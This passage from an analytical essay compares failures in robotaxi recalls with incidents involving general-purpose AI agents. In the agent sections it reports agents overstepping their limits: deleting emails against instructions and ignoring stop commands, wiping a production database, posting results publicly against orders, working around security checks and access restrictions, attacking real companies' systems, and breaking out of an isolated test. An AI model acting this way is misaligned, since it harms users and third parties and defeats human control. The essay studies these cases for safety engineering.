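| Zoox, lane lines (2025) | P | P | ? | Performance failure, doubtful |
| Waymo, flooded road (2026) | G | G | G | Gap |
| Waymo, freeway construction (2026) | P | G and P | G and P | Both, doubtful |
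| Zoox, smoke at a fire (2026) | P | ? | P | Performance failure, doubtful |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes (2026) | P | P | ? | Performance failure |
| Waymo, officers' hand signals (2026) | G | G | ? | Gap, doubtful |

Specification gaps contributed to four of the fifteen recalls and performance failures to eleven, with one recall counted in both groups and one unknown.

Better evidence could change the classification of seven recalls. The pole recall's classification depends on whether engineers or a learned model assigned the low damage score. Waymo joined its two explanations for the freeway entries with "and/or", so either could account for all of them. The hand-signal recall might concern software that lost track of an officer's order, which would make it a performance failure. The other four are Zoox's recalls over hard braking, the fallen rider, lane lines and smoke. Gaps would have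 contributed to nine recalls (60%) if all seven involved one, and to only the school bus and flood recalls (13%) if none did.

The flood entry is better supported because Waymo said that, after detecting the water, its cars "may slow but not stop", as quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026).

The table doesn't list every robotaxi recall. It omits, for example, Cruise's software recalls over left turns in 2022 and hard braking in 2024. Press counts are less reliable than counts of the filings. *Waymos Recalled Over Risk They’ll Drive at Speed Into Freeway Construction Zones*, a repost of a news story, called the June 2026 recall Waymo's fourth since February 2024, but the filings show it was the sixth.

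### Counting harm and repeat incidents

The only known serious injury in these recalls was to the pedestrian Cruise's robotaxi dragged, and that was mainly a performance failure. Including vehicles with a human supervisor changes the result. The Tempe crash and the two Florida crashes killed three people, and each involved at least one specification gap. But an inattentive driver or operator also contributed to all three deaths, and the NTSB investigates few crashes in this depth, so these cases can't establish which cause does the most harm.

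Counting repeat incidents doesn't give a stable answer either. The filings and their summaries describe roughly 126 events, 97 of them in recalls classified as performance failures. Zoox's lane crossings make up 62 of those 97. Without them, performance failures account for 35 events, gaps in the requirements for 14, and the mixed freeway recall for 13.

Of the illegal school bus passes, the figure of 14 includes only the 12 citations that Waymo attributes to its rule conflict. The Austin and Atlanta school districts had counted 32 illegal passes by January 2026. If the rule conflict had caused all of them, the total for gaps would rise to 34, almost equal to the total for performance failures. At least one pass had a different cause, so 34 is too high, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on what counts as an event.

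Whether a problem recurs after a fix is a better measure of how hard it is to solve. Waymo's change to the ranking of its school bus rules may have worked, since the best-documented later incident had a different cause. Its cars continued to enter closed freeway lanes after the company had raised the priority of construction zones. These cases suggest that a gap in the requirements, once found, can be easier to fix than a performance failure, but two cases are too few to support a general rule.

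### What recalls leave out

Specification gaps should be over-represented in recalls, because a company files a recall when a behaviour could recur across its fleet, and a missing rule is missing from every car that runs the software. A single misread shadow is less likely to lead to a recall. Yet performance failures are more common than specification gaps even among recalls. This is modest evidence against the claim that unspecified situations cause most failures. It isn't stronger because cars with the same trained network can also share the same error in recognition or prediction.

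The table is also biased in the other direction, toward performance failures, because no company has published its requirements. Most of the performance failures are classified that way on the assumption that the developer had a general rule, such as a ban on hitting solid objects. If the written requirements lacked such a rule, some of these recalls should count as gaps in the requirements.

Recalls also can't show how often a car meets an unlisted situation and handles it well. A robotaxi that slows down for a loose horse and passes it safely gives NHTSA no reason to investigate. Counting only the failures therefore overstates *f*ᵤ, the probability of failure in an unlisted situation, and the argument depends on that probability.

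Some serious events are missing from the table because they did not lead to a recall. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during normal drop-off hours. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV towards the school and had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and opened an investigation. The crash could have resulted from a gap in the requirements if Waymo did not require its cars to be more cautious around a school at drop-off time, or from a performance failure if it did and the car didn't comply. It could also have been unavoidable.

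### Where the gaps were

All four gaps in the table concern what the car should do: stay behind a bus, stop for water, avoid a construction zone, or keep obeying an officer who is out of sight. Most of the performance failures concern what the car perceived or predicted, such as the path of a towed pickup or the position of a fallen rider. Developers used learned networks for perception and prediction before other driving tasks.

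Engineers may have written much of the faulty decision logic by hand. Waymo had deliberately included the feature that moved its cars out of the way of school buses. Cruise's rule for collisions and Uber's one-second pause in braking also look hand-written, and both contained wrong assumptions. These are requirements errors of the kind that Lutz and HSE described, so they are weak evidence that learning creates gaps. But Waymo doesn't disclose how its software set the priorities in the freeway case, and a network could have learned them.

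A supporter of the argument could reply that the classification itself produces this pattern. A learned component has few detailed requirements of its own, so an outsider can only compare its behaviour with a rule for the whole vehicle. Since the vehicle should not hit a pickup, the outsider classifies the error as a performance failure, even if it happened because nobody thought to include such pickups in the training data.

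That is a fair description of the method. Classifying at the component level would count several more recalls as requirements gaps, including those over the pickup and perhaps the fallen rider. But it would also count nearly every error by a learned component as a gap. The claim that unspecified situations cause most failures would then be true mostly by definition, and it would no longer help a developer decide whether to write more requirements.

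### Disengagement reports and crash data

There are few recalls to study, and larger datasets rarely record the cause in a useful form. Companies testing on California roads have had to report disengagements, in which a human takes over or the software hands back control. Fu and colleagues found visible errors in these reports, but each could result from a missing requirement or from a failure to meet one. The number of disengagements also depends on how cautious the human drivers are.

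Similarly, crash reports can show that an automated vehicle stopped suddenly and was hit from behind, but not whether its requirements called for the stop. NHTSA's crash-reporting data covers many more events than the recalls do, but the companies write the reports and can leave out the detail that matters. For example, Waymo's report on what was very probably the hidden-officer crash left out the officer's order to stop.

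Crash data also misses failures that don't end in a collision. The defect caused a robotaxi to hit something or somebody in six of the ten recalls classified as performance failures, but in only one of the four that involved a gap, the one over hand signals. A study limited to crashes would therefore probably understate the share of failures that involve gaps. These recalls are a small sample, but a larger crash dataset would still exclude the same kinds of failure.

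### Why a low crash rate doesn't settle the question

Waymo's overall crash rates compare well with those of human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo vehicles in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, but that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

These figures are good evidence about overall safety. They also make it unlikely that Waymo's cars mishandle every unlisted situation, since the cars must have met a great many by now. But a crash rate combines all causes, including other drivers' mistakes, and very different mixes of causes can produce the same rate.

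Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 100 failures per 100 million miles, 80 of them performance failures and 20 resulting from gaps in the requirements. Its developer then makes one of two improvements.

| | Performance failures | Failures from gaps | Total | Share from gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| After better perception | 10 | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| After equal progress on both | 24 | 6 | 30 | 20% |

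The total falls by 70% in both cases, but gaps cause most of the remaining failures in only one. Better perception can make gaps the main remaining problem without adding any new ones. The claim that unspecified situations cause most failures could therefore become true as the technology matures, even if it is false today.

Rare situations could move the share in the same direction if Koopman is right that much of the remaining danger has a heavy tail. The spacecraft data is a reason for some caution, because engineers were still correcting code and design more often than adding requirements long after launch. An operator could find out which row of the table describes its fleet only by recording, for each failure, whether a requirement had covered the situation. No robotaxi company has published such a record.

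## What the driving record implies for general-purpose AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent is a model, usually a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes these agents, which take on an open-ended set of tasks, from domain-specific agents, which have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools those tasks need. A robotaxi is closer to a domain-specific agent because it only drives.

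In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser at NHTSA, argued that driving software and language models both guess the next output from patterns in their training data, and both struggle when the world doesn't match that data. Her slides, *Deploying AI*, extend her lessons to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker". She also wrote in the 2023 article that a language model may give people nonsense while a self-driving car can kill them, but that contrast has dated because agents now delete databases and publish software.

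A robotaxi's developer writes nearly all of its requirements, while an agent's user writes some of the agent's requirements minutes before it acts, and these are often incomplete. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, lists the ability to work from underspecified goals as a defining trait of an agent. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) warns that agents without common-sense context can misread such instructions. A user who types "clean up my inbox" hasn't specified whether that includes deleting anything, but an agent that needed every detail spelled out wouldn't save the user any work.

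In machine learning, underspecification also has a narrower meaning, which is that the training data and tests don't determine how a model will behave on other inputs. For example, the retrained network might or might not recognise a towed van. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) makes the more general point that a model's design determines how it learns, but not what it learns. An agent can therefore fill a gap in the user's instruction with behaviour that neither the user nor the developer chose.

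### Agent incidents under the three tests

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she says the inbox was so large that the software compacted its record of the conversation and lost her instruction, and the agent then started deleting emails.

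In April 2026 a coding agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a startup. Its founder, Jer Crane, said publicly that he had configured the agent with "explicit safety rules", according to the Australian Computer Society.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two more cases. An internal model posted its results on the public site GitHub after being told to post them only to the company's Slack channels. In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and worked around a security check that blocked it.

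Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents that broke into the real systems of three organisations during exercises that were meant to be simulated.

As in the table of robotaxi recalls, "G" means a specification gap and "P" means a performance failure. The user's instructions count as requirements.

| Incident | Coverage | Compliance | Remedy | Classification |
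|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted emails | P | P | ? | Performance failure |
| PocketOS database | P | P | ? | Performance failure, doubtful |
| Results posted on GitHub | P | P | P | Performance failure |
| Search for private solutions | ? | G and P | G and P | Both, doubtful |
| Real systems attacked, Claude Opus 4.7 | G | G | G and P | Both |
| Real systems attacked, Claude Mythos 5 | G | G | G and P | Both, doubtful |
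| Real systems attacked, Anthropic research model | G | G | G | Gap |

The PocketOS entry is doubtful because it relies on the founder's account. The search for private solutions exposed a gap in OpenAI's controls, which checked each action separately, so every step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence. Getting around a security check was probably also a performance failure, but OpenAI doesn't report what the model had been told about such checks.

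These cases can't show how common each cause is, because companies and users chose which incidents to publish. An agent that ignores a clear instruction makes a more interesting story than one that wasn't properly instructed.

### A broken instruction and a false one

OpenAI's model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The user had told it to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions tell participants to submit them on GitHub. A fixed priority would have settled this correctly, so it wasn't a true rule conflict. The user's instruction about where to post should override a document the agent reads along the way. The test environment also blocked outside access, which was another reason not to post on GitHub.

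Part of OpenAI's remedy supports this classification. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs and trained the new model to remember them better. It doesn't claim that forgetting caused the GitHub post.

In Anthropic's case, the instructions themselves were wrong. The agents had to break into a machine on a network and retrieve hidden information. The prompt described the network as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where the agents could look. But they did have internet access, because Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about the set-up. An agent that trusted the prompt could therefore attack a real company while carrying out the task and still meet every requirement it was given.

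Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software and settings around the model). The company stands to benefit from that conclusion, but the compliance test supports it for the early part of each run. Anthropic also thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the agents off the internet.

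The wrong prompt is a weaker excuse once an agent has evidence that its target is real, and the three models responded to such evidence differently. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but then decided it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. Its package ran on 15 real systems. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, and stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

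Opus 4.7's safety training almost certainly required it to leave real companies alone. If so, its persistence was a performance failure. Mythos 5 is closer to the Cruise robotaxi that misjudged where it had hit a pedestrian, because it applied a sound rule to a mistaken picture of the situation. Anthropic warns that the three cases weren't a controlled comparison, so they are only weak evidence that newer models behave better.

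The six runs were among 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A developer that read a few hundred transcripts would probably have found none of them.

### Which driving lessons carry over

Tesla told owners where to use Autopilot but let them switch it on elsewhere, and PocketOS's written rules for its AI agent were similarly unenforced. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blames the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway, which hosted the database, let a single call erase the data and the backups stored with it without asking for confirmation, and the agent had access to far more than its task needed.

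*Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends enforcing limits in code outside the model. An agent that copies customer records into Salesforce, for example, should be able to reach only the customer database and Salesforce. This works because the job is narrow. An agent that researches any topic a user names needs access to most of the web, so a list of allowed sites would block very little.

Agents can also look for ways around a limit, which no car in the driving record did. OpenAI's model spent an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up. Enforcing a limit is still better than only writing it down, but the enforcement has to work against the agent as well as the user. That makes it harder to engineer than locking Autosteer off on certain roads would have been.

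General-purpose agents also have to choose a safe fallback, though the stakes are lower in most tasks. Cruise's car dragged a woman during a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. Stopping can also do harm. Cummings describes 20 Cruise vehicles that lost contact with their operations centre and caused a massive traffic jam.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) gives software examples. An agent told to update a record only if nobody has changed it should abort when somebody has. If the user's permission to make the change has been withdrawn, the agent should refuse or refer the matter to a person. Trying to clean up can be worse than aborting or refusing. One OpenAI model found its machine clogged with stuck processes and issued a command to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out before it did any damage. Reversing an action also doesn't always undo its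 effects. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it.

An agent can safely pause most software tasks, unlike a car, which can block an ambulance when it stops. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises that in high-stakes work an agent should ask or abstain rather than make a confident error. That is a reasonable default, but it fails when stopping partway through a task is dangerous. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some customers in neither database, so its developer has to specify in advance whether it should finish, reverse the move or hold everything in place.

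Yue's lost instruction resembles the police order that lapsed when a truck hid the officer. The instruction had worked on her small test inbox but failed on the large one, so a test has to be long enough to make the agent lose the instruction. This problem should be easier to solve for a software agent than for a car. A program can store "do not delete" outside the conversation and block deletions until the user approves them, whereas a car has to infer from what it detects on the street when an order has ended. The developer would still have to specify what counts as approval, since "Looks good, carry on" could refer to the deletions or only to the suggestions.

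Stopping the agent needs its own requirement. Yue sent several stop commands from her phone, then had to run to the computer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent continued despite the commands.

Waymo's school-bus rules clashed only after an update made a clash more likely, and the two instructions about where to post results had a similar history. They had always conflicted, but earlier models gave up on the GitHub step, so the conflict caused no incident until a more persistent model attempted the task. This is a single case. Ranking the user above any document is a less simple fix than it looks, because users often want an agent to follow the instructions in a file, such as the steps for installing a program.

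It is unclear whether patched problems return as often as Waymo's freeway entries did. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions with its new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones. On 20 July 2026 it reported that there had been no serious circumvention since it restored access several weeks earlier. The next day, according to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first statement concerned a model in internal use and the second an evaluation, so they don't contradict each other, but a company that fixes a behaviour in one setting still has to check the others.

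Developers of agents have an advantage over developers of automated vehicles because they can rerun a written task thousands of times without building a physical test street. However, OpenAI cautions that a model may not repeat the same action when replayed.

### Where the comparison weakens

A robotaxi developer starts from a traffic code that settles most questions about who goes first. An AI agent may face a user's request, an employer's policy, a website's terms and a text file it happens to open, and no public code ranks them. Outsiders therefore can't use the law as a partial substitute for an agent's unpublished requirements, as they can with cars.

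The arithmetic of rare situations also depends on a fleet meeting them by chance. Agents face prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document for the model to follow. An attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it, so a situation that would arise by accident once in a billion tasks can arise every minute. The driving record is almost entirely about safety, which Khlaaf defines as protecting the surroundings from the system, rather than security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings.

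Agents have no equivalent of recall filings. The public learned of these incidents from company posts, a founder's complaint and a user's joke about her inbox. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, attributes the harm to a model "malfunction" caused by misconfigured test environments. That wording combines two causes that the three tests are meant to separate.

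The evidence on agents is better than the evidence on robotaxis in one respect, because agents' instructions are written down and developers can often read the model's reasoning. Anthropic could therefore report what was in its prompt and why Mythos 5 dismissed the warning signs.

### Asking before acting

An agent that doesn't understand an instruction can ask the person who wrote it. Robotaxis can ask for help too, but according to Koopman (2026), this works only if the car detects the unusual situation and reduces the risk, the call gets through, a skilled assistant is free, and that assistant understands the scene and has the authority to act. Waymo had too few assistants available during the San Francisco power cut, and in Austin an assistant misunderstood the scene at a school bus. An agent usually has more time than a robotaxi, and its user already knows what the instruction meant.

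A simple rule would be to ask whenever

*p* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the agent has misunderstood, *H* is the harm if it has, and *c* is the cost of interrupting the user. Suppose a question costs two minutes. If there is a 1% chance of deleting the wrong database, and rebuilding it would take 10,000 minutes, the expected loss is 100 minutes and the agent should ask. If there is a 10% chance of getting the tone of a draft wrong, and fixing it would take five minutes, the expected loss is half a minute and the agent should just write the draft.

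The weak point is *p*, because the agent has to estimate it. Mythos 5 considered whether the internet was real, which was the right question, but answered it wrongly without consulting anyone. The PocketOS agent told Crane afterwards that it "didn't verify" what its action would do. It would be safer to require approval for actions with a very large *H*, however confident the agent is.

Asking too many questions is also a problem, because users who have approved 50 harmless requests may stop reading new ones, much as Tesla drivers stopped watching the road. OpenAI made its first safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

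### Permitted conditions or general principles

Cummings wants regulators to define operating boundaries for systems that use AI and to issue permits based on them. Khlaaf would define such boundaries by writing an operational design domain for each intended use, covering the application, the people involved, the ways harm could occur, the groups it could affect and the assets at stake. She argues that nobody can assess a general model's risks across every possible use, and compares this to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than flying vehicles in general.

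A domain of this kind makes "not permitted" the default, which suits agents with access to bank accounts or production servers. It wouldn't have prevented every incident above. The PocketOS agent was meant to edit a startup's code, so the deletion would have fallen within any domain its owner would have written. Even for driving, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes listing every conceivable situation as impossible.

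AI companies mostly rely on the other approach. They publish model specifications, which describe how they want their models to behave. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the detail and openness of OpenAI's Model Spec extremely helpful, though he disagrees with the company about the long term. A general principle such as "avoid irreversible damage" applies to cases that nobody listed. But like "obey the police", it doesn't give a test team a clear pass or fail. It also depends on the model recognising when it applies, and Mythos 5 misjudged the facts even though it had the right principle.

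Khlaaf's more basic objection is that alignment with human values is one kind of system requirement, and a system can meet its requirements and still cause harm. In her driving example, the system requirement is that a car take the appropriate lane for a turn, and the safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 m/s². Engineers derive the safety requirement by asking what could go wrong when the car behaves as intended.

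An equivalent for a coding agent might read:

> The agent shall not delete stored data unless a separate backup exists and a person has approved the deletion after seeing which data it affects.

A test team could check this rule in an afternoon, and it would have applied at PocketOS, where the backups were on the same volume as the live data. A company could put such rules in a model specification, but someone who has thought about deletion would still have to write them.

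*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches. In its example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest. The first layer checks the plan against the instruction, the care home's policies and ethical rules, and returns a doubtful plan for clarification. The second checks current conditions against an operational design domain, so it keeps the robot out of a room where a clinical procedure is under way and limits its speed in a dim corridor. The third monitors the robot's movement.

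If the three layers' guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all of them hold is at least

1 − (1 − *p*₁) − (1 − *p*₂) − (1 − *p*₃)

If each of the three guarantees holds with 99% probability, all three hold together with at least 97% probability, even if their failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to estimate these probabilities reliably from agents' records, or how to keep the estimates valid as conditions change. Each guarantee also depends on an assumption about the layer before it or the surroundings. Anthropic's exercises, for example, relied on an unchecked assumption that the test machines had no internet access.
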